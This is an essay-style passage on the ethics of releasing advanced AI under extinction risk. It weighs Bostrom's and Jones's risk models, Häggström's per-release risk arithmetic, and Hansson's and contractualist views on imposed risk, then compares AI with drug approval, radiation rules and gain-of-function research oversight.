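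Bostrom writes in a footnote to the paper that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model therefore gives the same score to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and to a plan that certainly kills 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call that plan monstrous, so a good life expectancy score doesn't make a plan acceptable. Bostrom has responded that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, and that the lottery would leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives. Both points are reasonable, but they appeal to values that life expectancy doesn't measure, so they also support critics who want the calculation to include more than life expectancy.

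### How much risk is more wealth worth?

AI might also make people much richer. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how much risk of extinction faster growth could justify. In the simplest model in his 2023 working paper of the same name, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of ending humanity each year people use it. Jones calculates how many years of use would be best.

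The answer depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 for an average American and a year's consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. A 1 per cent risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of a year's consumption. The AI adds 10 per cent, so it is worth using. The ratio rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and need extra goods less. When it reaches 10, another year of growth is no longer worth the risk.

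How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling, however rich a person becomes. Jones reports the results for 1, 2 and 3, and the row for 1.5 follows from his formula.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption grows by a factor of | Total risk of extinction |
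|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.3 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, it is best not to use the AI at all, whichever γ is right. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

The Splitting Infinity blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* puts people's measured γ at around 1.5. It also notes that investors who act as if γ were 1 end up with very risky portfolios, perhaps because that approach is so sensitive to wrong probability estimates. Anyone unsure of the risk of extinction has the same reason to avoid the top row.

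With γ at 2, well-being has a ceiling, however wealthy people become. On Jones's figures, the average American is now at 6 and the ceiling is 7. A single gamble on infinite wealth would therefore be worth taking only if the risk of extinction were below about 14 per cent. The true limit would be lower, because ordinary growth would provide some of that wealth anyway. Jones expects poorer people to accept larger risks because they are further from the ceiling.

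Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer. Extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra goods, and he finds that large reductions in mortality could justify large risks of extinction. For both Jones and Bostrom, then, the case for accepting a large risk depends on the promise of much longer lives, which nobody has yet been able to test. The promise of economic growth is better supported, since people can already measure some of what AI does for productivity, but for most values of γ it justifies only a small risk.

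In a later paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) points out that American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's national income per head. With his central figures, including a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the next decade, the best level of spending on AI safety is 15.8 per cent of national income a year. Most of his other scenarios justify at least 1 per cent, although the best level can be zero if the risk is very low and spending does little to reduce it.

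Like Bostrom, Jones counts only people now alive. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which gives no special weight to future generations, justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. So someone who counts only people now alive and accepts the usual value of a life has good reason to spend money on reducing a high risk before accepting it.

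Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives another reason to expect the harms before the benefits. Most production depends on a chain of tasks, so automating some of them achieves little while people still have to do the rest. A computer can invert a matrix instantly, but a person must decide which matrix to invert. Large gains will therefore come only when AI can do nearly all the tasks, whereas someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one link. An AI that was superhuman only at software could already help someone hack the financial system. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the essay implies that total growth will rise only modestly in the medium term, even if AI improves very fast.

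### Two per cent, thirty-five times

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2 per cent, reasoning that the hope of AI saving humanity from the many other dangers we face is worth that much risk.

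Häggström declines to say how much risk he would accept, but he thinks the present risk is well above that level. He begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing the driver, the passenger and two members of the passenger's family. No sensible person would agree. He grants that a new AI model can do far more good than saving five minutes, but it also puts far more than four lives at risk.

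Even if 2 per cent is an acceptable limit on the risk of catastrophe from AI development as a whole, it is too high for each release. A company allowed to take a 2 per cent risk with one model would presumably be allowed to take it again with the next, and so would its competitors. If the risks are independent, the probability of getting through *n* releases without a catastrophe is 0.98ⁿ. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore about 18 per cent after 10 releases and just over 50 per cent after 35. To keep the total risk for 35 releases below 2 per cent, the risk from each would have to stay below about 0.06 per cent, or one in 1,700.

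The risks may not be independent. If the danger depends entirely on whether current training methods can produce a hostile system at all, 35 similar models together might be hardly more dangerous than one. But companies release new models because they can do more than the old ones, so a safe record with weak systems becomes weaker evidence about each new one. A risk limit for each release also includes no rule for when a company should stop releasing models.

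A company that defends each of 35 releases by pointing to the same future cure counts that cure 35 times. It should compare either the whole benefit of the cure with the total risk of all the releases, or the risk of one release with how much that release raises the chance of a cure. Bostrom avoids this mistake by modelling a single launch, but a company that applied his threshold to every new model would make it.

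### Small chances of enormous benefits

If there is no limit on the size of a hoped-for benefit, it can make up for any uncertainty. With *p* at 0.001 and no discount, a promise of 1,400 years justifies a 3 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a promise of 1.4 million years justifies a 97 per cent risk. Bostrom himself thinks that copying people's minds onto computers could allow lives far longer than 1,400 years. A developer who lost an argument about probability could always justify the release by promising a larger benefit, without new evidence.

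Blaise Pascal gave the best-known argument of this kind in the seventeenth century. He argued that a person should live as a believer, because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. But many other promises of infinite reward are possible, some of which require the opposite behaviour, and a person cannot choose between them by expected value alone.

The same reasoning can also inflate warnings. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Including the 10 million billion people who might live in the future, according to one of Bostrom's estimates, raises the figure to 10 billion. On Bostrom's largest estimates, which include people living in other galaxies or as computer simulations, even a chance of one in a million trillion trillion would amount to trillions of expected deaths. Häggström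 doubts that anyone should take such numbers literally, because even crossing the road probably has a higher chance than that of setting off a global disaster. He gives the figure of 8,000 serious weight but doesn't think it settles the matter.

One response is to limit how much any outcome can count, as Jones does in effect when γ is 2 or more. Discounting the future also sets a limit. At 3 per cent a year, even an endless life counts for no more than about 33 years, so at *p* = 0.001 no promise of a longer life could justify a risk of even 0.1 per cent. But it is hard to defend a limit on benefits without also limiting harms, and if harms are limited, the deaths of eight billion people might count as not much worse than the deaths of one billion.

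Another response is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, such as one in a million. People do this in daily life, usually with good reason. This fails when someone takes the same small risk many times, or imposes it on so many people that some will almost certainly be harmed.

Very small probabilities are also hard to establish. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, three physicists examined whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Häggström recounts that they concluded this was very unlikely, but added that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made further work "highly desirable". Their conclusion was right. But if an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, and one in a thousand such arguments contains a serious mistake, the possibility of a mistake matters much more than the calculated risk. A tiny probability of a vast benefit deserves the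 same suspicion, since the person who proposes it has usually guessed the figure.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Most people offered a prize for drawing a red ball would rather draw from an urn with 50 red balls and 50 black than from one with the two colours in unknown proportions. Decision theorists have proposed several rules that allow for this preference for known probabilities. Under a well-known one, *maxmin expected utility*, we calculate each act's expected value for every set of probabilities that the evidence allows, then choose the act whose lowest expected value is highest. Unlike the rules that Greaves considered for complex cluelessness, this one usually gives a definite answer.

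Suppose the evidence allows any *p* from 0.001 to 0.5, and any risk of catastrophe from 1 to 10 per cent. Not launching is worth 40 years, while launching is worth from about 37 years on the least hopeful figures to about 713 on the most hopeful. Someone who took the middle of each range would expect about 360 years from launching and would launch, but someone who followed the maxmin rule would compare 37 with 40 and not launch.

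The rule is very cautious, and a slightly less cautious version reverses the result. If the best case counts for even 1 per cent of the decision and the worst case for 99 per cent, launching is the better choice, because 713 years is so much more than 40.

The rule does not always favour delay, either. Suppose a less careful rival will launch a system with a 20 per cent risk unless this developer launches first. The worst case for holding back is then about 33 years, which is lower than 37. But the claim about the rival is also a prediction, and a developer who relies on it should have to show that the rival exists and that launching first would stop the rival's launch.

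A developer can satisfy the rule without proving that the life extension will come. If it has no rival and the risk of catastrophe is still at most 10 per cent, it only has to show that *p* is at least about one in 300. That is a low bar for a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. The bar is low because a year of life in the thirtieth century counts as much as next year. With a discount of 3 per cent, the developer would have to show that *p* is at least one in seven.

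## What is owed to people exposed to a risk they did not accept and cannot inspect?

An expected-value calculation adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Bostrom's model can favour an early launch because the average person would gain, even if the young and healthy would do better to wait. Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the simpler example of a polluting factory in Sweden. The country as a whole gains more from the factory than it loses in health, but the neighbours bear the whole health risk and receive only a small share of the money, so the favourable total gives them no reason to accept that risk.

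Hansson also doubts that the option with the best total outcome is always the right choice. In his example, gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and only one repairman can stop it. If the manager sends him in, he has a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion. If the manager lets the gas out instead, each of 10,000 people nearby has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and ten if the gas is let out. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. Many people will think this doesn't justify ten expected deaths, but Hansson claims only that refusing can be rational. The case looks very different if the repairman volunteers, even though the expected deaths are the same, so something besides the number of deaths must matter.

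### Harming people and failing to help them

Most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help them. A surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five dying patients. Similarly, a release that kills people seems worse than a delay that leaves a disease untreated.

This distinction usually gives extra weight to causing harm rather than forbidding it outright. Suppose that causing one death counts as much as failing to prevent ten. To be justified, a release that would kill about 100 people would have to save more than 1,000. If the benefit had only a one in ten chance of arriving, the release would have to save more than 10,000 people if it did arrive. There is no agreed weight, but any weight above one raises the standard that an unproven benefit must meet.

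People who speak of an "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting for a treatment can reply that the distinction between harming and failing to help means little to such patients. Whether a delay counts as harm also depends on who causes it. A developer that chooses to wait fails to help, but a company doesn't ordinarily owe strangers a medicine that doesn't exist yet. A government that forbids a release does something closer to harm, like a policeman who holds back a man throwing a rope to a drowning swimmer.

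But suppose the rope has a heavy hook on the end and there are children in the water nearby. The policeman now has a good reason to hold the man's arm, and a better one if the man can't see a swimmer and only believes there might be one. So a ban needs a justification too, but the danger to other people can provide it. If the hook hits a child, the man has harmed that child even though he was trying to save someone else.

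### Hansson's rule for imposing risks

Hansson starts from a prima facie right not to be put at risk by other people's actions, which holds unless something overrides it. The right can't be absolute, because it would then forbid driving through a town, which slightly raises the residents' risk of dying. A strict defender of rights also can't ignore every risk below some fixed probability. As Robert Nozick observed, even stealing a pin violates a right in the strict-rights tradition, so there is no principled place to draw such a line.

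Hansson therefore asks what could override the right, and tries a series of rules:

- *Somebody's benefit outweighs the risk.* This would let the Swedish factory endanger its neighbours for other people's profit.
- *The person at risk gains more from it than she loses.* This would stop nearly all traffic, because a stranger's driving does nothing for her.
- *She either gains from the risk herself or shares it with others in a system that benefits her.* Drivers can now share the roads, but people can exchange only risks of the same kind.
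- *The risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.* She can now live near a factory whose product she never uses, while its customers live near a factory that supplies her. But this would also allow a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society.
- *That system is also equitable.* She must receive a fair share of its advantages.

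Hansson adopts the last rule as a preliminary proposal. Under it, a developer can't justify a release just by showing that the benefits exceed the harms. The developer must also give the person at risk, whom Hansson calls Ms Smith, a sufficient reason for exposing her in particular.

The developer could answer that the relevant system is all of modern technology. Ms Smith may gain nothing from this release, but she has gained from vaccines and cheap electricity, which put other people at risk. This is a fair point about ordinary harms, but it shows that Hansson's rule depends heavily on how large a system we consider. Almost nothing passes if the system is a single release, while almost any product passes if it is all of modern technology, because nearly everyone is better off with technology than without it.

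A sensible way to avoid both extremes is to ask whether the system would serve Ms Smith just as well without the practice in question. She would probably be worse off if nobody drove, but not if the factory fitted a filter. Under this test, the developer would have to show that its release serves people like her better than a later or more restricted one would, and it can't show that with a benefit nobody can check. The exchange of risks also works only if people who lose in one place can gain in another, which would be impossible after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

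### Justifying a release to each person

Contractualism, whose best-known version is T. M. Scanlon's, makes a similar demand. A policy must be justifiable to each person, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject it. Contractualists compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one person's death. When a policy is risky, some contractualists measure a person's objection by her prospects before the outcome is known (*ex ante*), and others by how things turn out for her (*ex post*).

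Suppose a company plans to release a system that gives each of a million people a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, perhaps because criminals will use it to attack hospital computers. About ten of those million people will die. The system might also lead to a cure for a disease that will otherwise kill 1,000 other people, but nobody has established the probability of the cure, *c*. Someone who counts only expected lives would approve the release if 1,000*c* is greater than 10, so if *c* is above one in 100.

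The release is much easier to defend if it is judged by each person's prospects. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* explains that, on this view, the strength of a person's claim depends on the policy's expected value to her. Each of the million people loses a one-in-100,000 chance of survival, while each patient gains a chance of *c*, so the patients have the stronger claims as long as *c* is above one in 100,000. If *c* is one in 1,000, the prospects test permits the release even though the company expects to kill ten people to save one.

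The release is much harder to defend if it is judged by outcomes. Somebody among the million will almost certainly die, and that person can object that the policy led to her death. If the cure never arrives, nobody would have lost anything by waiting, so her objection succeeds. If it does arrive, a patient would have had an equally strong objection to waiting, and perhaps the greater number of patients can break the tie. But the company has to decide before it knows whether the cure will arrive. One natural approach is to count the victims' objections in full, because somebody will die, and to discount the patients' objections by *c*, because the release may save nobody. Under this approach, the company may release the system only if the cure is certain.

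The table also shows what happens if causing a death counts ten times as much as failing to prevent one.

| Way of judging the release | *c* needed if both count equally | *c* needed if harming counts ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected lives | above 1 in 100 | above 1 in 10 |
| Each person's prospects | above 1 in 100,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |
| Each person's outcome | certainty | even certainty is not enough |

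Both contractualist tests have serious problems. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the outcome test as a viable option, but accepts that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities. Air travel, for instance, will almost certainly kill somebody on the ground eventually. The version in the table also depends oddly on whether people die separately or together. If the system had a one-in-100,000 chance of killing all million people at once, the expected number of deaths would still be ten, but probably nobody would die, so the company could discount every objection. The test is therefore stricter about ten scattered deaths than about a small chance of a million deaths, which makes it a poor guide to catastrophic risk.

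*On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the prospects test has implications that most contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends judging by outcomes instead. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that the prospects test gives moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are. Suppose the company could find out which ten people will die. Each would then face certain death, and each one's objection would outweigh any patient's unless the cure was also certain. The same ten people die whether or not the company looks up their names, so the test rewards a company for not finding out whom it will hurt. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under, which would also give some weight to the roughly 999,990 people who live with the danger but are unharmed.

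A further proposal affects how we should treat *c*. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that we should discount people's objections for objective risk but not for mere ignorance. An untossed coin involves objective risk, at least on the usual view, whereas a coin that has already landed under a cup involves only ignorance. An unproven cure seems more like the covered coin, because the system either can find it or can't, and nobody knows which. In that case, the developer can't treat each patient as holding a lottery ticket with a one-in-1,000 chance of winning. The patients may have strong claims or no claims at all, and the developer needs evidence to tell which.

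Most people also think that victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the prospects test can't explain this. If a policy was justifiable to everyone beforehand, its victims seem only to have been unlucky. A developer could promise compensation anyway, but it would first have to find the victims. Hansson imagines a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10 to 10.5 per cent. Five more people get cancer, but the difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so nobody can identify the five or even tell that they exist. Victims of an AI system that made fraud slightly more common could be just as hard to find.

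### Who could consent?

Häggström compares the release of an advanced AI with medicine, where doctors need a patient's informed consent. If everyone had a veto, one person could stop any project that affects many people, and technological progress would halt. But under any weaker rule, as Hansson wrote in a 2006 paper that Häggström quotes, some people lose "the right to opt out", so it would be wrong to call the result informed consent.

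If a person could veto a release because it endangers her, a patient could also veto a delay because waiting endangers him. Hansson calls the result of such mutual vetoes "a society of stalemates". Asking what people would agree to under fair conditions doesn't help much, because fair-minded people use different rules for uncertain choices. Someone who judges by the average outcome and someone who judges by the worst case could disagree about Bostrom's launch even if neither knew how old or ill they were.

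Häggström concludes that AI companies need collective consent instead. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. When he wrote in August 2025, he saw neither. American politicians now argue about AI openly, as the replies to Altman showed, but people vote for a governor for many reasons, and doing so does not amount to accepting the risks of a particular model.

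A majority's consent, even when well informed, doesn't make a risk fair to the minority who bear it. The 10,000 neighbours of the chemical factory, for example, could easily outvote the repairman. An American election would also exclude more than nine in ten of the people a global catastrophe would kill. Häggström wants regulation in the United States first, because the leading companies are there, and binding international agreements shortly afterwards.

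The case for asking people before exposing them to a risk grows with the size of the possible harm and the difficulty of reversing it. Altman's distinction between scams and catastrophe suggests that he would accept something similar. A defender of the companies can reply that no electorate approved the railway, the car or the internet before people began to use them, and that few people would now want to give them up. This is a good argument against requiring a vote on every new chatbot, but it is less convincing as a general rule, because nobody voted on leaded petrol either, and it poisoned children for decades. Societies could also respond to the harms of cars as they appeared, with speed limits and seat belts. They couldn't do this after a loss of control that left nobody able to correct it.

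### Future people and present harms

The people who would gain from a release may not have been born yet. Longtermism is the view that we should give great weight to how our choices affect the far future, because so many people might live then. In *A Sleight of Hand*, a commentary in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Tumilty (2024) accuses longtermists of letting abstract and uncertain benefits for an unlimited number of future people outweigh concrete harms to people alive today. She adds that this often serves the status, power and profits of those who make the argument. Her commentary responds to *AI and the falling sky*, which argues that talk of human extinction distracts from the harms AI is already doing and from the fair sharing of its risks and benefits.

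A longtermist can answer that future people are abstract only to us, and that their suffering will be as real to them as ours is to us. Counting them also usually weighs against a hasty release, because there could be so many of them. Suppose humanity could flourish for a million years, with every year equally valuable. We would lose only 0.001 per cent of that value by delaying ten years, so the delay would be worth accepting if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one in 100,000. Bostrom's case for accepting high risks depends on leaving out future generations, so Tumilty's charge doesn't apply to his model.

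It does apply to a developer who claims that AI must come quickly to protect humanity's whole future from other dangers. Such a developer multiplies a guess by the number of future people, and the people it puts at risk now can't inspect that guess. Tumilty is right that a decision-maker's self-interest is a reason to examine their argument more closely, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Häggström has some sympathy for longtermism but now regards it as "an impractical detour", since an AI that might kill everyone alive is bad enough.

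### Tools that nobody can explain

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine need not rule out AI systems whose workings nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also done harm by trusting plausible explanations. Surgeons removed as much breast tissue as possible on the theory that this would stop cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is poor, careful testing matters more than explanation. If a doctor rejects the more accurate of two tools because nobody can explain it, patients may die.

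London's defence applies only to specific tasks on which testing has confirmed a system's accuracy. He discusses a neural network, a kind of program that learns patterns from data, which predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The program could help to predict who would die under normal care, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care might have killed people. London would also compare a system with normal care in trials before doctors relied on it.

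Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) build on this argument in *Justifiability and AI*, holding that people can trust a reliable system without understanding it, as long as the way it distributes benefits and harms is ethically well justified. Patients trust paracetamol, whose workings are still partly unknown, because of the trials behind it and the institutions that oversee them. If people thought the drug regulator didn't care about safety, its approval would mean little to them. Understanding a system can also make people trust it less. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, fully open program for allocating donated organs that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car.

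London's argument lets test results take the place of an explanation, so it doesn't help a developer whose promised benefits are both unexplained and undemonstrated. London can defend aspirin because trials and long experience show that it relieves pain. A developer that releases a system in the hope of future cures can neither explain how the system will find them nor show that it has found any. If the promised benefit is "curing disease" in general, there isn't even a specific task to test. The developer can still use London's argument for tasks on which the system has passed good tests, such as reading scans, but it can't count accuracy on scans as evidence that the system will find cures.

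### What may the people at risk ask to know?

In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a right to explanation because they have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which includes having a say in the rules, adapting to them and contesting mistakes. For example, in 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a secret and complex program to evaluate teachers and fired some of them partly because of their scores. Those teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why. The right applies mainly to powerful institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as employers and welfare offices.

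A right must not be too burdensome for those who have to respect it, so Vredenburgh asks institutions to explain their main rules and the reasons for them, rather than every step of a calculation. They should also provide free experts to help people use this information. For example, an Australian government program for detecting welfare fraud spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it sent false debt notices to people with seasonal jobs. Once this method was public, people could challenge the notices without knowing exactly how the program had handled their own case. Vredenburgh is more willing to let institutions use opaque procedures to hand out benefits than to impose harms or decide whether people get what they are entitled to.

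Her argument doesn't transfer fully to the release of an AI system. The company usually makes no decision about Ms Smith in particular, so an explanation may not tell her how to avoid the harm. But she still has an interest in influencing the decision beforehand and holding the company to account afterwards. When American agencies invite comments on a proposed rule, they also publish their reasons, because most people couldn't respond usefully to the text of the rule alone. Ms Smith has much the same difficulty if a company tells her only that it has judged the release to be worth the risk.

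London and Vredenburgh can therefore both be right. A company can have good reasons for using a system that nobody fully understands, but it should still disclose why it released the system, because Ms Smith needs those reasons to judge whether the company has treated her fairly.

### When can the evidence stay secret?

Some secrecy is justifiable to the people at risk. If testers find that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, publishing the instructions it gave would put those people in more danger. Patients whose records a company used in its tests also have a claim to privacy. In both cases the company can withhold the details but still publish what it tested, what it concluded and why it released the model.

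Commercial secrecy is harder to justify to Ms Smith, because the company gains from it while she bears the risk. Babic and colleagues note that some systems are black boxes only because their developers claim them as trade secrets. Vredenburgh thinks a right to explanation gives us reason to reconsider the laws protecting such secrets. A company can fairly keep its code from competitors, but if it also withholds the evidence that the system is safe or useful, it asks her to accept a risk so that it can protect its profits. She could reasonably refuse unless independent reviewers had seen the evidence and were free to publish an unfavourable verdict.

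Partial disclosure can mislead people even if everything in it is true. Suppose a useless diagnostic tool has a 5 per cent chance of passing any one test by luck. A company that runs 20 independent tests has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one pass, and it could publish only the passes. Reviewers therefore need to know about every test the company ran, and they can be more confident that none is missing if the company registers its tests before it sees the results.

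Secrecy is easier to defend for evidence of danger than for evidence of benefit. A description of how a model helped someone attack a power station could help another attacker, but a trial showing that patients live longer rarely helps anyone do harm. A company that says its evidence of benefit is too dangerous to publish should therefore have to explain why, at least to reviewers who can check the explanation.

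## What proof of benefit must other dangerous technologies give?

Medicine already has independent reviewers who can see a company's confidential evidence and reject its product. To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must give its trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and prove that the drug is both safe and effective. Governments also weigh benefits against dangers when they regulate radiation or fund research on deadly viruses, but they accept much weaker proof of benefit in those cases.

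### Medicines

Before 1962, an American manufacturer had to show only that a new drug was safe, and it could start selling the drug after 60 days if the FDA raised no objection. Congress changed the law after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for better data. Although the problem with thalidomide was safety, Congress also required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective, and it banned sales until the FDA had approved them.

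Since 1962, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required the FDA to reject a drug if there is no "substantial evidence" that it will do what its label claims. The Act defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical trials, that would let qualified experts responsibly conclude that the drug has the claimed effect. The company has the burden of proof, so the drug stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive.

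The FDA traditionally took this to mean at least two successful trials, though since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. A second trial makes the evidence much stronger. Suppose that one in ten of the drugs that reach this stage works, that a trial detects a working drug 80 per cent of the time, and that a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing by luck. One success then raises the probability that a drug works from 10 per cent to about 78 per cent, and a second raises it to about 99 per cent.

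The FDA also applied the new standard to drugs already on sale. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of these for years, and patients had presumably felt better after taking them, so popularity was poor evidence of benefit.

Waiting for proof was very hard on people with AIDS in the 1980s, and many campaigned for faster access to experimental drugs. In 1992 the FDA introduced *accelerated approval* for serious diseases. A company can sell a drug after showing that it improves an indirect measure, such as a laboratory result, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit to patients. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trials fail.

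A drug can improve an indirect measure of health and still harm patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. When researchers compared the drugs with a placebo, they found that two of them more than doubled the death rate.

### Aducanumab: release before the benefit was confirmed

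Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug from the American company Biogen, shows what can happen when a regulator approves a product first and asks for proof of benefit afterwards. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. Biogen tested it in two trials of the same design, with about 3,300 patients in total, and stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Later data showed that patients on a high dose in one trial declined 22 per cent more slowly than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The high dose showed no benefit in the other trial.

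In November 2020, the FDA asked eleven outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. Brain scans had also shown swelling or bleeding in about 40 per cent of patients on the high dose, though most of them had no symptoms. The FDA nevertheless granted accelerated approval in June 2021, and three of the advisers resigned. The agency reasoned that the drug clearly removed amyloid and that this was reasonably likely to help patients.

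The FDA approved aducanumab before its benefit was verified and gave Biogen until 2030 to finish a confirmatory trial. In 2022, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials, and few people took it. In January 2024, with the benefit still unverified, Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial, citing its priorities rather than any concern about the drug.

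The FDA's reasoning about amyloid may have been partly right. A related drug, lecanemab, also clears amyloid, and in a large trial it slowed decline by 27 per cent, or 0.45 points on the same scale. The FDA gave it full approval in 2023, though some doctors doubt patients would notice so small a difference. The problem with aducanumab's approval was that it depended on a later test that Biogen never finished.

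Even when the later test takes place, regulators can be slow to act on the results. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on sale until 2023. Congress has since allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, which makes it harder for a company to start selling a drug and delay the trial.

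### Radiation

The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of experts, recommends three rules for ionising radiation, the kind that can damage DNA. Any decision that changes people's exposure should do more good than harm, which the Commission calls *justification*. Even then, doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, and nobody should exceed a fixed limit except as a patient.

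The Commission can't enforce its advice, but governments have largely adopted it. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards, governments may authorise only practices they judge justified. European Union law requires member states to justify each new type of practice before anyone adopts it, and to consider reviewing existing ones when there is important new evidence about how well they work or how they affect people. In effect, anyone who wants to use radiation must persuade a government beforehand, and may lose permission later if the benefit does not appear.

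The rule does exclude some uses. The Agency's standards treat it as unjustified to add radioactive material to toys or cosmetics, or to X-ray people for art or publicity. For much of the twentieth century, shoe shops used X-ray machines to show customers how their shoes fitted. The benefit was so small that almost any harm would outweigh it.

But justification requires much less evidence than drug approval. A government may count economic and social benefits, and nobody has to run a controlled trial. The Commission asks only that the overall balance be positive, and leaves the search for the best alternative to others. Governments may also want the technology they are judging. In 2010, British ministers declared two nuclear reactor designs justified, partly because they expected the reactors to provide secure, low-carbon electricity. The first British plant to use either design was still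 unfinished in 2026. The delay postponed the reactor's radiation as well as its electricity, so it undermines the decision less than it might seem to. With many AI releases, however, the harms can begin years before the promised benefits.

The dose limit protects people in a way that justification cannot, because a factory may not expose its neighbours to more than the limit, however much it benefits the rest of the country. This answers part of Hansson's objection to judging risks by the total alone. For members of the public, the limit is usually one millisievert a year, on top of natural and medical exposure. On the Commission's estimate of about a 5 per cent risk of fatal cancer per sievert, a year at the limit adds a risk of roughly one in 20,000.

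### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Virologists sometimes alter a virus to learn how it might become more dangerous, which is called *gain-of-function* research. In 2012, several groups reported strains of H5N1 bird flu, which is often fatal in humans, that could pass through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would help with surveillance and vaccines, while opponents feared that an accident or a terrorist could start the kind of pandemic the research was meant to prevent. In 2014, the US government stopped funding some of this research while it considered what rules to adopt.

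An official study then tried to compare the risks with the benefits. According to *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), the study put numbers on the risks of accidents but described the benefits only in words. A laboratory accident must lead to a known series of events to cause a pandemic, and analysts can estimate the probability of each event from accident records and models of how diseases spread, though these estimates are very uncertain. But researchers often can't even list the possible benefits, and not knowing what they will find is one of their reasons for doing the research.

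Defenders of unverifiable benefits can cite the recreation of the 1918 influenza virus. Critics complained at the time that the scientists who recreated it promised only vague future benefits. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the work has since plausibly produced tangible benefits and may have helped officials manage the 2009 flu pandemic. The claim about 2009 comes from the scientists who recreated the virus, so it isn't independent evidence. Still, a benefit that nobody can specify in advance may turn out to be real. To know how often this happens, we would also need to count the projects that promised vague benefits and produced none.

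The government ended the funding pause in 2017 with a set of criteria for reviewers. *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), from the White House science office (OSTP), recommended that a project go ahead only if its potential benefits to society justified its potential risks and no feasible, equally effective method would be safer. The guidance did not bind the agencies that fund research. Its criteria resemble a principle that *Gain-of-Function Research* attributes to the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and his co-authors, who took it from the ethics of experiments on human subjects. They argue that reviewers should compare a risky study with safer research and count only the benefits that the safer research wouldn't provide.

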